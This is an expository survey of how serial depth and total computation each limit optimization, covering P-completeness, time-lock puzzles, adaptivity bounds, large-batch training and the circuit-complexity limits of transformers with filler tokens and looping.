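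Suppose a parallel decision procedure always earned at least some fixed share of the best possible reward. We could run it on the same circuit paired with chains of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more gates, and find the length at which it starts choosing the chain. That length would give the depth of the deepest 1 to within a constant factor. A circuit of 1,000 gates needs only eleven chains, and all the comparisons can run at the same time, so the whole method would still be parallel. If NC ≠ P, no parallel method can do this, so for any parallel decision procedure and any share, however small, there is a game in which the procedure earns less than that share of the best possible reward.

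The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that can reason serially before it acts, and it doesn't rule out a parallel procedure doing well in most games. Liu and colleagues also describe how training may avoid the theorem's limit, by using a long serial computation to discover a good policy in advance and compress it into a shallow one. Capping an agent's steps or operations at run time doesn't restrict that training.

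An agent can also replace serial depth with guesses. To learn where a policy leads after n steps, it can guess whole sequences of events and check every step of each sequence in parallel. But the number of guesses it needs grows exponentially with n.

Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which simulated robots learned to move. On the humanoid, the hardest of three tasks, networks with 8 layers of 256 units did better than networks with 4 layers of 4,096 units. By a rough count of the connections between layers, the deeper networks do less than 1 percent as much computation per decision as the wider ones. Depth clearly helped here, but the experiment doesn't show whether the shallower networks were unable to compute equally good behavior or training just didn't find it.

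### Typical cases, rough answers and harder problems

P-completeness concerns the worst case. A parallel algorithm may still solve most of the instances that arise in practice, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that average instances of many of the problems they discuss may be easier to parallelize.

They also acknowledge that a rough answer may be enough. A planner can look only a few steps ahead and estimate the rest, which often works well and needs less serial depth. A cap on serial depth will hardly restrain an agent that can get most of what it wants this way. The game with the two circuits shows that for some decisions even a rough answer can't be found in parallel, but Liu and colleagues built that game for the proof. They conjecture that similar cases are common, because approximating some other problems, such as linear programming, is also P-complete.

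The most important exception for a study of optimization is the class of problems beyond P, where, according to Liu and colleagues, the main obstacle is exponential work rather than serial depth. Finding a password by trial and error is a simple example. Many planning and design problems appear to be similar, because people can check a proposed solution quickly but know no quick way to find one. On such problems, an agent reaches its limit on total operations long before its limit on consecutive steps.

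This exception weakens the paper's opening example. Liu and colleagues contrast easy Sudoku puzzles, in which a solver can fill many squares independently, with hard ones that supposedly require a long chain of deductions. But Sudoku, generalized to grids of any size, is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. With exponentially many processors, one could avoid the long chain of deductions by trying every way of filling the grid at once.

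### Time-lock puzzles

Proving that a problem is P-complete does not show how to produce a hard instance of it. Cryptographers have a practical use for such instances, and their puzzles are the clearest example of serial depth as a limit. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (1996), Rivest, Shamir and Wagner wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it before a chosen time. A bidder could seal a bid until an auction closed, or a diarist could lock a diary for fifty years.

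They first considered encrypting the message with a key short enough for a computer to find by trial and error in the chosen time. This fails because N computers finish the search N times faster, and because a lucky solver may find the key early. Their solution was repeated squaring. The creator multiplies two large secret primes p and q to get n, picks a starting number a, and hides the key behind the value

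b = a^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. To find b, the solver squares a, takes the remainder, squares the result, and so on, t times in all.

With n = 253 and a = 2, ten squarings give 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and finally 71. Someone who knows that 253 = 11 × 23 can skip the successive squarings. Euler's theorem lets them replace the exponent with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), which here is 10 × 22 = 220. The exponent 2^10 = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 144, and 2^144 mod 253 is also 71. The saving is small in this example, but with a 2,048-bit n the creator needs only a few thousand multiplications, even if the solver needs trillions.

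Rivest and colleagues knew of no way to spread the squarings over many computers, though some parallel work is possible within each squaring. Many computers are then no better than one, but a fast computer is better than a slow one. Pietrzak notes in *Simple Verifiable Delay Functions* that the solver's need for t squarings in sequence is a conjecture. It also depends on a limit on the solver's total computation, since anyone with enough computation to factor n can take the creator's shortcut.

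In the puzzle, a chain can achieve far more than the same amount of sampling. Suppose an agent wants only to read the message, and the key has 160 bits. One random guess succeeds with probability 1 in 2^160, so finding the key counts as 160 bits of optimization. Eighty trillion squarings in a row could be enough to find it with certainty, while eighty trillion random guesses would succeed with probability about 1 in 2^114. The two approaches use about the same total computation if a guess takes as much as a squaring.

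### The puzzle that was meant to last 35 years

In April 1999 Rivest set a puzzle of about 80 trillion squarings for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. He meant the puzzle, which became known as LCS35, to take 35 years. Rivest explained the estimate in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*. A computer of 1999 could do about 3,000 squarings per second, and he assumed that speeds would rise by 22 percent a year until 2012 and by 7.5 percent a year after that.

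Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved the puzzle on April 15, 2019, after a little over three years of computation. According to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, he used an Intel processor of the kind found in home computers. A team also solved it on May 10, after two months. It used an FPGA (a chip whose circuits the user can configure) and a new squaring algorithm by Erdinç Öztürk.

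Neither solution reduced the number of steps in the chain. Rivest said that the challenge of doing 80 trillion squarings "remains unbroken" but that a single squaring had become much faster than he had predicted. His forecast implies about 65,000 squarings per second for a 2019 computer. Fabrot's computer averaged nearly 800,000, and the FPGA about 15 million. Squaring a large number involves many small operations that a chip can do at the same time, so special circuits can make each step faster without removing any steps.

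The puzzle therefore fixed the number of squarings but not the time they took, and one of its two solvers needed about twenty times as long as the other. In 1996 Rivest and colleagues had expected the hardware of consumers and of large intelligence agencies to differ in speed by only a small constant factor. An operator who limits an agent's hours to limit its consecutive steps has to make a similar assumption about the fastest hardware the agent could use. MIT has since issued a new puzzle, which MIT CSAIL expects to take at least 15 years (*Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*, 2019).

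### Mining and verifiable delay functions

Blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, use both parallel and serial puzzles. In proof-of-work mining, which Bitcoin uses, computers compete to add the next block of transactions. Each computer feeds different numbers into a scrambling function until an output falls below a threshold. The attempts are independent, so a miner with twice as many machines finds blocks twice as often. Bitcoin regularly adjusts the threshold because the puzzles would otherwise be solved faster as more machines joined.

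A verifiable delay function takes a set number of consecutive steps to compute, but anyone can check the result quickly. In the original time-lock puzzle, an observer who doesn't know the factors of n can check the result only by repeating the squarings. Pietrzak added a short proof that the solver can publish along with the result. The design of the Chia blockchain, which relies on such a function, motivated his work.

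These functions can also produce random numbers that nobody can manipulate. Several people each contribute a number, and the delay function turns the combined contributions into the final result. The last contributor might want to try many numbers and submit the one that gives the result she likes best. With a thousand machines she could test a thousand numbers at once, but she would learn none of the results before the deadline if the delay is longer than the time she has. Designers must choose a delay long enough even for the fastest hardware anyone might own, which requires the same kind of forecast that Rivest made in 1999.

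## The case that both count, round by round

A failed guess in mining doesn't help in choosing the next one, so only the number of guesses matters. Repeated squaring is the opposite extreme, since no step can begin before the previous one ends. Most searches fall somewhere between, and an agent's progress in them depends on both the number of rounds (batches of simultaneous evaluations) and the number of evaluations in each. How many more evaluations per round it takes to make up for having fewer rounds depends on how much the results of one round help in choosing the next batch, which varies by problem.

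### Searching a sorted list

Suppose an agent has to find where a new number belongs in a sorted list of 999,999 numbers. There are a million possible places. If the agent makes one comparison per round, each time with the middle of the remaining entries, it finds the place in 20 rounds. If it can make 999 comparisons at once, it first compares the new number with 999 evenly spaced entries. That leaves 1,000 possible places, and another 999 comparisons identify the right one. The search then takes 2 rounds and 1,998 comparisons.

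Snir (1985), in *On Parallel Searching*, gives the general rule. With p comparisons per round, the agent can divide the list into p + 1 stretches and discard all but one, so a list of n entries takes about log(n + 1)/log(p + 1) rounds. No method that looks at p entries per round does better in the worst case. For the list of 999,999 numbers this gives:

| Rounds | Comparisons per round | Total comparisons |
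|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999,999 | 999,999 |
| 2 | 999 | 1,998 |
| 3 | 99 | 297 |
| 6 | 9 | 54 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 |

In every row the agent finds one place in a million, or about 20 bits, so whether a limit on comparisons stops it depends on how many rounds it has. With 100 comparisons it can find the place in five rounds but not in four, which would take more than 120.

The table also shows that extra processors can be a poor substitute for more rounds. With 999 processors, the search is only ten times as fast and uses a hundred times as many comparisons. Even this speedup assumes that all the processors can read the result of a round at once. If only one processor at a time can read a given memory cell, sharing the result with 999 processors takes about ten steps, because the number of informed processors can roughly double with each step. Snir proved that on such a machine the time spent on coordination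 cancels nearly all of the gain. A round can therefore contain several consecutive steps, and the number of rounds is a good measure of serial depth only when an evaluation takes much longer than sharing and comparing the results.

The trade-off between processors and time varies by problem. *Tight comparison bounds on the complexity of parallel sorting* completes the analysis for sorting a list of n items. Apart from constant factors, sorting speed grows in proportion to the number of processors, p, until p reaches n, and beyond that only in proportion to log(1 + p/n). For a million items, going from a million processors to a billion makes sorting only about ten times as fast.

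Extra rounds hardly help if the list isn't sorted. *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds* (Brânzei, Paparas and Recker, 2020) compares sorted and unsorted lists when an agent has k rounds to find an item. In a sorted list, the agent needs on the order of k·n^(1/k) queries, a number that falls steeply as the first few rounds are added. In an unsorted list, a randomized search that always succeeds needs n(k + 1)/(2k) queries on average, give or take one. For a million items, that is a million queries in one round, 750,000 in two, and about 500,000 with no limit on rounds. Checking a wrong entry rules out only that entry, so another round helps only by giving the agent a chance to stop early.

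### How many bits a round can add

The same kind of counting gives a ceiling on optimization strength. Suppose that in each of D rounds an agent evaluates W candidates and learns only which of them is best. Each round has W possible results, so D rounds have W^D possible sequences of results. If the agent's method is fixed, the sequence determines the outcome it ends up with. It can therefore end up with at most W^D different outcomes. (Randomness doesn't help, since the argument applies to each way the coins might fall.)

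Now suppose that the good outcomes make up a share v of the space, and that the agent starts with no idea where they are. Each of the outcomes it could end up with is then good with probability v, so the probability that any of them is good is at most W^D × v. To have a realistic chance of success, the agent needs this number to be around 1 or more. Taking logarithms gives the ceiling:

strength in bits ≤ D · log₂ W

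If the agent only has to succeed half the time, the ceiling is one bit higher. *General lower bounds for evolutionary algorithms* (Teytaud and Gelly, 2006) proves a more general version for any method that gets one of a finite number of answers in each round.

A million evaluations can produce very different ceilings, depending on how the agent arranges them:

| Rounds | Candidates per round | Ceiling in bits |
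|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,966 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 332,193 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 500,000 |

A single round is best-of-N, and it comes close to its ceiling of log₂ N bits. With more rounds, the ceiling grows in proportion to the number of rounds, D, but only with the logarithm of the number of candidates per round, W. An agent that loses half its rounds therefore has to square W to keep the same ceiling. For example, 500 rounds of a million candidates have the same ceiling as 1,000 rounds of 1,000 candidates, but take 500 times as many evaluations.

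But many searches stay far below this ceiling. If the six-digit lock clicks for each correct digit, a thief who can try all ten digits at once on identical copies of the lock needs only six rounds. The ceiling is 6 × log₂ 10, or 19.9 bits, and the thief reaches it exactly by finding one code in a million. Without the click, the chance of finding the code in N tries is at most N in a million, whether the thief makes them one after another or all at once. When a failed try rules out only the option tried, the gain is about log₂ of the total number of evaluations, however many rounds the agent takes. Anyone who cites the 10,000 bits in the table as evidence that depth makes an agent powerful has to show that the problem resembles the lock with the click.

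The ceiling also rises steeply if a round reveals more than its winner. There are 1,000! ways to rank 1,000 candidates, so a complete ranking can carry about 8,500 bits instead of 10. One round that reveals a complete ranking has about the same ceiling as 850 rounds that reveal only the winner. Counting possible results then no longer shows that the agent needs many rounds, but it also doesn't show how the agent could turn a ranking into a much better candidate. Teytaud and Gelly constructed cases in which a full ranking beats selection, though they described their most extreme example as of theoretical interest only.

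The argument also assumes that the agent doesn't know beforehand where the good outcomes are. For a trained language model, the ceiling therefore applies only to the bits the search adds.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies closely fit this description. In each round, these search methods make random changes to the current candidate and keep the best result. They compare scores without using the exact values, so each round gives them only a few bits of information.

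Suppose such a method has to set 100 dials, each to within about a thousandth of its range. There are about 1,000^100 possible settings, so finding the best one takes about 1,000 bits of information. With one comparison per round, the method needs at least about 1,000 rounds. If it tries 1,000 changes at once and keeps the best, it gains at most 10 bits per round, so it still needs about 100 rounds and 100,000 evaluations. Teytaud and Gelly concluded that the speedup from this kind of parallelism is at most logarithmic, as it is when searching a sorted list.

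The limit is looser for methods that keep several candidates. There are nearly 2^1,000 ways to select the better half of 1,000 candidates, so a round can in principle yield about 995 bits, and counting bits no longer rules out a speedup proportional to the number of processors. *Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms Performing Pairwise Comparisons* gives upper bounds on the speedup for two popular methods of this kind, differential evolution and particle swarm optimization. The speedup is at most proportional to the population when the population is about as large as the number of dials, and at most logarithmic when the population is larger.

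*Parallel Black-Box Complexity with Tail Bounds* (2019) locates the point where extra processors stop paying their way in searches over strings of n zeros and ones. It considers methods that make each new string by randomly changing an earlier one, without favoring any position or value. With λ evaluations per round, any such method needs at least on the order of

λn/log λ + n log n

evaluations to find a unique best string. Dividing by λ gives the number of rounds. The second term then shrinks in proportion to λ, but the first shrinks only in proportion to log λ, so it dominates once λ is large.

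Where this happens depends on the function that scores the strings. If the score is the number of ones in the string, a search over 1,000-bit strings can make full use of at most a few dozen evaluations per round, ignoring constant factors. If the score is the number of ones before the first zero, it can use about 1,000. For strings of n bits, the second search needs far more evaluations in total, on the order of n² instead of n log n, but not many more rounds in sequence. The number of evaluations a search can use per round is again the ratio T₁/T∞, with evaluations in place of instructions.

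*Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2025) applies the same counting to a method that adjusts trained language models by randomly changing some of their weights. The simplest version compares each altered model with the best so far on the whole training set and keeps one bit, recording which did better. With 150 comparisons in sequence, it can produce at most 2^150 different models, or 150 bits. Picking the best of 150 independently altered models can produce only 150, or about 7 bits. Three separate runs of 50 comparisons, with a final choice among the three results, can produce 3 × 2^50, or just under 52 bits.

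Labiad and colleagues used this count as a safeguard against overfitting, where a model does well on its training problems for reasons that don't carry over to new ones. If any one fixed model has a probability q of scoring misleadingly well on a training set, the probability that the selected model does so is at most q times the number of models the procedure could have produced. More training problems make q smaller, so more comparisons are safe. For a set of 7,473 grade-school mathematics problems, they allowed 100 to 150 comparisons, or about three times as many if three parallel runs shared them. In one experiment of the second kind, 300 comparisons raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B on new problems from 56.9 percent to about 64. Runs with 450 and 600 comparisons gained 5.6 points instead of 7.1, but each number of comparisons was tried only once, so the difference may be chance.

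This is a working example of mild optimization through a limit on effort, specifically on bits. Counting evaluations would not distinguish 150 comparisons in a row from 150 at once. However, the procedure guarantees only that a high score on the training problems means a high score on similar problems. If the score rewards the wrong thing, the procedure optimizes for the wrong thing on new problems too.

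### Adaptivity

The limits found by counting possible results do not apply to methods that use gradients. A gradient gives the direction and steepness of the slope at a point, and an exact one contains unlimited information, as Teytaud and Gelly noted. Yet for some problems, even a large batch of gradients does not come close to replacing many rounds.

*An Optimal Approximation for Submodular Maximization under a Matroid Constraint* (2018) describes an algorithm's adaptivity as the number of sequential rounds it needs when each round can include polynomially many evaluations. Eric Balkanski and Yaron Singer introduced the measure to optimization in 2018. Adaptivity is serial depth counted only in rounds of evaluation, ignoring all other computation. Bounds on it concern information, so they don't depend on P ≠ NC or any other unproven assumption. But they apply only to an agent whose sole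 way to learn about the function is to evaluate it, since an agent that can read the function's code may find a shortcut.

Balkanski and Singer applied the measure to convex functions, which are shaped like a bowl, in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (2018). They considered functions of n variables on a ball of radius 1 and allowed the functions to have sharp creases. Gradient descent, which takes one gradient per round and moves downhill, gets within about 1/√T of the lowest value after T rounds if the slope is never steeper than 1. They proved that with fewer than about n^(1/3) rounds, no algorithm improves on the rate achievable with one query per round, even if it can make polynomially many queries in each round and choose them at random. With a million variables, n^(1/3) is 100, so the error after 100 rounds is still about 0.1 however many processors are used,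 ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. A similar bound holds for functions that also curve upward everywhere at some minimum rate.

Proofs of this kind use a function whose pieces can be found only in order. The function can be pictured as a surface made of many flat pieces tilted in random directions. Guesses near the starting point reveal only the first piece. The second appears only far enough down the slope of the first, and the third only far enough down both. In a space of many dimensions, almost every guess is nearly at right angles to a randomly chosen direction, so even a huge batch of guesses will almost certainly miss the hidden slopes, and each round reveals about one new piece.

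Arkadi Nemirovski published a parallel lower bound in 1994, and *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (2018) describes its own contribution as limited because it is so close to his. According to *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (2018), Nemirovski's conjecture about the true number of rounds then saw no progress until shortly before 2018. The same paper extended the bounds to regions other than the ordinary ball and pointed out that parallel hardware clearly does help compute the gradient at a single point. Similarly, special chips made each squaring in the time-lock puzzle faster without reducing the number of squarings.

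*Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization* (2019) raised the threshold up to which gradient descent is the best parallel method from about n^(1/3) rounds to about √n, or 1,000 rounds for a million variables. Beyond that threshold, an algorithm can do better by querying many random points around its current position and averaging the results, which smooths out the function's creases and allows larger steps. Processors can therefore replace some rounds when the agent needs high accuracy relative to the number of variables, but almost none when rough accuracy in a very large space is enough. These are worst-case results for convex functions, and neural network losses are not convex, so the numbers don't carry over to training.

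### Problems with short chains

The tradeoff between serial rounds and total computation is often much better when the task is to choose a set of items. Suppose a city wants to place k sensors to cover as much ground as possible. A new sensor adds less when many others are already in place, because their areas overlap. Functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular. The usual greedy method runs for k rounds and in each one adds the sensor that increases coverage most. It always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible coverage.

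The greedy method looks inherently serial because each choice depends on all the earlier ones. *A polynomial lower bound on adaptive complexity of submodular maximization* (2020) notes that its adaptivity is close to the worst possible. Several groups independently found algorithms that can add many items at once and come within ε of the same 63 percent, using on the order of (log n)/ε² rounds, where n is the number of items to choose from. Because of diminishing returns, an item's contribution can never recover once it drops below a certain level, so the algorithm can discard that item. If each round discards a constant share of the remaining items, about log n rounds are enough.

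The factor 1/ε² matters in practice. To choose 10,000 sensors out of a million possible sites, the greedy method takes 10,000 rounds. An algorithm with a guarantee of 53 percent (ε = 0.1) takes around 1,400, ignoring constant factors. At ε = 0.01 the formula gives about 140,000, which is worse than greedy. *A polynomial lower bound on adaptive complexity of submodular maximization* proves that the number of rounds has to grow polynomially as the guarantee approaches 63 percent.

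Even fewer rounds are needed when there is no limit on how many items can be chosen, even though adding an item can lower the value. *Unconstrained Submodular Maximization with Constant Adaptive Complexity* (Chen, Feldman and Karbasi, 2018) gives an algorithm that comes within ε of half the best possible value in about 1/ε rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, however many items are available. Earlier algorithms that guaranteed more than a third of the best value needed rounds in proportion to the number of items available.

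A cap of 100 rounds would keep an agent from getting within about 0.1 of the minimum of a hard convex function with a million variables. The same cap would hardly hinder an agent that only needs a set with a little under half the value of the best unconstrained set. An operator who doesn't know which kind of problem the agent faces can't tell from the number of rounds how strongly it can optimize.

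### Steps and examples in training

Training neural networks is the clearest practical case of this exchange. At each step, the training program computes gradients on a batch of examples, averages them and adjusts the weights. It can process the examples in a batch at the same time, but it must run the steps in sequence. The batch size therefore sets the balance between serial depth and work.

With a small batch, the average gradient is noisy, and much of each step goes in a useless direction. Doubling the batch removes half of the noise variance and makes each step more useful. Once the batch is large enough for an accurate gradient, further examples add almost nothing. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) captures this in one equation for the number of steps S and the number of examples E needed to reach a given level of performance:

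(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

Here S_min is the number of steps needed with enormous batches, and E_min is the number of examples needed with tiny ones. The ratio E_min/S_min is the critical batch size. At that batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. Suppose S_min is 10,000 steps and E_min is 10 million examples, so that the critical batch size is 1,000:

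| Batch size | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110,000 | 11 million |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 million |
| 100,000 | 10,100 | 1.01 billion |

Increasing the batch size from 100 to 1,000 cuts the number of steps by more than four-fifths and uses less than twice as many examples, while increasing it from 10,000 to 100,000 cuts the steps by 8 percent and uses nine times as many examples. No amount of hardware brings the number of steps below 10,000 as long as the training method stays the same.

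The number of examples is the batch size B times the number of steps S, so the equation becomes S = S_min + E_min/B. This has the same form as the upper bound on parallel running time, T∞ + T₁/P, with B in place of the number of processors P. Redundant examples in an oversized batch correspond to idle processors in the greedy schedule.

The critical batch size varies widely between tasks. In the experiments of *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, it ranged from 20, for a small network trained on images of house numbers, to over 10 million. The noise in the gradients predicted it to within an order of magnitude. This noise can change greatly during a run, so no single batch size is right throughout.

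Later work measured this change directly in language models. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) continued training from the same checkpoints with different batch sizes to find the largest one that did no harm. For the OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, this critical batch size was near zero at the start, rose quickly and then leveled off. By enlarging the batch as training went on, they brought the smaller model to a slightly better result than the original run with 43 percent fewer steps. Some of the original steps had been needed only because of a poor batch-size schedule, much as a program may have a long chain of operations only because of how it was written.

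### What the disagreement turns on

In all these examples the agent needs a minimum amount of work and a minimum number of rounds, and which one it runs out of first depends on the problem. Someone who thinks total computation is the limit can accept every bound above and still expect most real tasks to resemble the unsorted list, while someone who thinks serial depth is the limit expects them to resemble the convex functions with hidden slopes.

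For language models, the dispute is about how many dependent steps a model takes before it answers, whether one long line of reasoning beats many short ones that use the same total computation, and how much time extra processors can save. The number of dependent steps in a single forward pass is the easiest of these to determine, because the network's design fixes it in advance.

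## What one pass through a transformer can compute

A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position, and passes the vectors through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step compares each position with other positions and takes a weighted sum of their vectors, and then a feedforward step applies a small network to the result at each position separately. Most models that write text are decoders, in which each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions.

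The vector for token 500 in layer 7 depends on the layer-6 vectors of tokens 1 to 500 but not on any other layer-7 vector, so the hardware can compute all positions in a layer at once. Information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so a result computed in layer 7 is available only from layer 8 on, even at later tokens.

A longer input adds parallel work to this computation but no layers. Only the sum in the attention step needs more serial steps, and their number grows slowly, because adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n parallel rounds. When the input grows from a thousand tokens to a million, the number of comparisons between positions grows a millionfold, while the serial depth at most doubles.

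### The TC0 result

The complexity class for computations this shallow is TC0. It contains the problems solvable by circuits whose depth is the same for every input length n and whose size is polynomial in n. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority (which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1), and each can take any number of inputs. TC0 includes sorting and the multiplication of long numbers. It lies inside NC, and most complexity theorists believe it is much smaller.

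Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0. They assumed that, for an input of length n, every number in the network has at most a constant times log n bits, and that the functions inside each layer need no more memory than that. This precision is enough to identify any position in the input but not to store the whole input in one number. Earlier proofs that transformers can simulate any computer assumed unlimited precision.

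The proof replaces the network with a circuit, piece by piece. A function of c·log₂ n bits has only n^c possible inputs, so three levels of gates can hold its complete table. This takes care of every operation on one or two positions. Adding up n numbers of this size takes a fixed number of levels, s, thanks to the majority gates. A layer then needs three levels to compare positions, s to add up the scores, three to weight the vectors, s to sum them and three for the feedforward step. With three more levels for the input, a transformer of d layers becomes a circuit of depth

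3 + (9 + 2s) · d

which does not depend on n. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* also shows that a machine with very little memory can write out the circuit, as the usual definition of NC requires. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) restates the limit in terms of logic. Whatever such a transformer computes, one can express as a statement about input positions that uses only "for every", "there is" and "for most" along with the basic logical connectives.

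Unless TC0 equals P, no fixed transformer can solve systems of linear equations of every size in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any network as easy to run in parallel as a transformer would have similar limits. Their theorem doesn't cover a decoder that reads its own earlier output, as in chain of thought.

### Rearranging five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and a list of n instructions tells us how to rearrange them. We want to know the final order. The obvious method is a chain of n steps, but any two neighboring instructions combine into a single rearrangement, and it doesn't matter which neighbors we combine first. Take these four:

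1. Swap the first two cups.
2. Move the last cup to the front.
3. Reverse the row.
4. Swap the last two cups.

Applied one after another, the four instructions turn ABCDE into BACDE, EBACD, DCABE and finally DCAEB. Alternatively, one processor can combine the first two instructions into "take the cups in positions 5, 2, 1, 3, 4" while another combines the last two into "take the cups in positions 5, 4, 3, 1, 2". Combining these two results gives DCAEB again, after two rounds instead of four steps. A list of 1,024 instructions takes ten rounds. Since five cups have only 120 possible orders, a processor can combine any two instructions by looking up the result in a table of 14,400 (120 × 120) entries.

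The tree still gets deeper as the list gets longer. Nobody knows a method of constant depth and polynomial size, and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists because of a theorem David Barrington proved in 1986. He showed that lists of rearrangements can imitate logical formulas. For example, the list "a, b, undo a, undo b" can act as an AND gate if a and b are rearrangements whose order matters. The list includes a and undo a only if the first input is 1, and b and undo b only if the second input is 1. If either input is 0, whatever remains cancels out, but if both are 1, some cups end up displaced.

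With five cups, this trick can be nested to any depth, and each level makes the list at most four times as long. A formula ten levels deep becomes a list of up to about a million instructions. If TC0 circuits could work out the result of every such list, they could also evaluate every logical formula. With four cups, repeated nesting eventually leaves every cup where it started, and constant depth is enough to work out the result of any list.

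### Filler tokens add width

An operator can enlarge a forward pass by putting meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. Each dot gets its own vector in every layer, which gives the model more room for intermediate results. But the dots are all there from the start, so the model processes them in parallel with the other tokens, in the same number of layers. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman point out in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that a polynomial number of filler tokens leaves the circuit's size polynomial and its depth constant, so the computation stays in TC0.

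Filler can make a large difference on problems within TC0. Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer model to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero, where each item is a short string of digits and items are added digit by digit, modulo 10. A list of 12 items has 220 triples, and one attention step compares only pairs. With filler, the model can use each dot to add up one pair, and the next layer can look for a third item that brings the sum to zero. The model reached 100 percent accuracy with dots, but without them its accuracy stayed low even after five times as many training steps.

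The model learned to use the dots only if its training also included written solutions that split into independent parts. Training on solutions whose later steps depended on earlier results didn't work, because the model can't use a row of dots to carry out such steps in order.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that, with polynomially many filler tokens, slightly idealized transformers can solve every problem in TC0 and nothing beyond it. To test whether an input of length n contains three positions that together have a certain property, they give each of n³ filler tokens one combination to check, and an attention step then counts the successes. Each additional "for every", "there is" or "for most" in the condition takes another layer. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) also proves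 that filler is enough to reach all of TC0. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), the type of attention and the width of the model hardly matter, but precision does. If the number of bits of precision stays constant as the input grows, the transformers can solve only the problems in AC0, a smaller class whose circuits lack majority gates.

Filler tokens thus allow something like best-of-N inside a single pass. With 1,000 of them, a model could in principle check 1,000 candidates at once and pick the best, as long as a few layers are enough to check each one.

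Filler did not improve the performance of Claude 2 or GPT-3.5 on common benchmarks, but it helps some later models. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested two large open models on short systems of equations. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31 to 61 percent and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36 percent. They then decoded DeepSeek V3's internal vectors and found that the intermediate values appeared in the same order across the layers as without filler, but were spread over the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning instead, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. The dots evidently let the model do more computation without adding serial depth, which was enough to help with equations this short.

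### More layers add depth

A designer can add depth by stacking more layers or by looping the existing ones, which adds serial steps without adding parameters. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that a looped transformer can solve the cup problem, and recognize every other regular language, if the number of loops grows with log n. A regular language is any pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check in one reading of the input.

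The same amount of looping solves graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one point of a network to another. The transformer starts by recording which points are directly linked. In each round it marks two points as connected if both already connect to a third point between them, which doubles the length of the paths it can detect. Ten rounds cover paths of up to 1,024 links. But the construction uses n³ filler tokens for a network of n points, or a billion for 1,000 points.

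Transformers probably need about log n rounds to solve connectivity in sparse networks. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) relates transformers to clusters of machines with limited memory, where every known method for this problem takes about that many rounds. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* proves that transformers with polylogarithmic looping and enough filler can solve exactly the problems in NC, so they cannot solve P-complete problems such as circuit value unless NC = P.

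Do trained networks need as much depth as the theory suggests? For *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal trained small transformers on the cup problem, using the 60 rearrangements that consist of an even number of swaps. They recorded the longest list on which a network was still at least 95 percent accurate, and fitted one line for depth and another for width. These are the lengths on the fitted lines:

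| Layers (width 512) | Length of list | Width (6 layers) | Length of list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23 | 128 | 9 |
| 12 | 55 | 256 | 16 |
| 18 | 132 | 512 | 23 |
| 24 | 313 | 1,024 | 30 |

Every 4.8 additional layers double the length, while doubling the width adds only about seven instructions. Depth also adds more length for the same increase in computation. Going from 6 layers to 24 roughly quadruples the operations per token, and so does going from width 512 to width 1,024, because the operations in a layer grow with about the square of its width. The extra layers raise the length from 23 to 313, while the extra width raises it to 30. These figures come from the best of several training runs on a task that Merrill and Sabharwal chose because it needs depth. They note that width may matter more on tasks that mainly require knowledge.

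### A bound without unproven assumptions

The limits on fixed-depth transformers discussed so far depend on conjectures such as TC0 ≠ P. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved a limit for decoders that doesn't depend on any such conjecture. Their task is a chain of L lookups in L tables, where the entry found in one table helps determine where to look in the next. The tables appear in reverse order, so the prompt begins with the table used last. Because a decoder can't read ahead, its computation at that table's positions can't take into account which entries will be needed.

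Chen and colleagues treat each stretch of the prompt as a player who knows only that stretch, and each layer as a round of messages between players. The size of the messages depends on the number of attention heads, their dimension and the numerical precision. After every round, they find a large set of different tables that produce the same messages. After L rounds, the player who has to answer still can't distinguish some prompts with different answers, unless the messages are very large.

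A decoder with L layers needs a size that grows as a power of n, while one with L + 1 layers needs a size that grows only as a power of log n, so the extra layer greatly reduces the width required. A network whose positions can read in both directions needs only about log L layers for the same task. The proof relies on the decoder's inability to read ahead, because a comparable bound for networks that read in both directions would settle long-standing open questions about circuits.

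### Finite models and learned shortcuts

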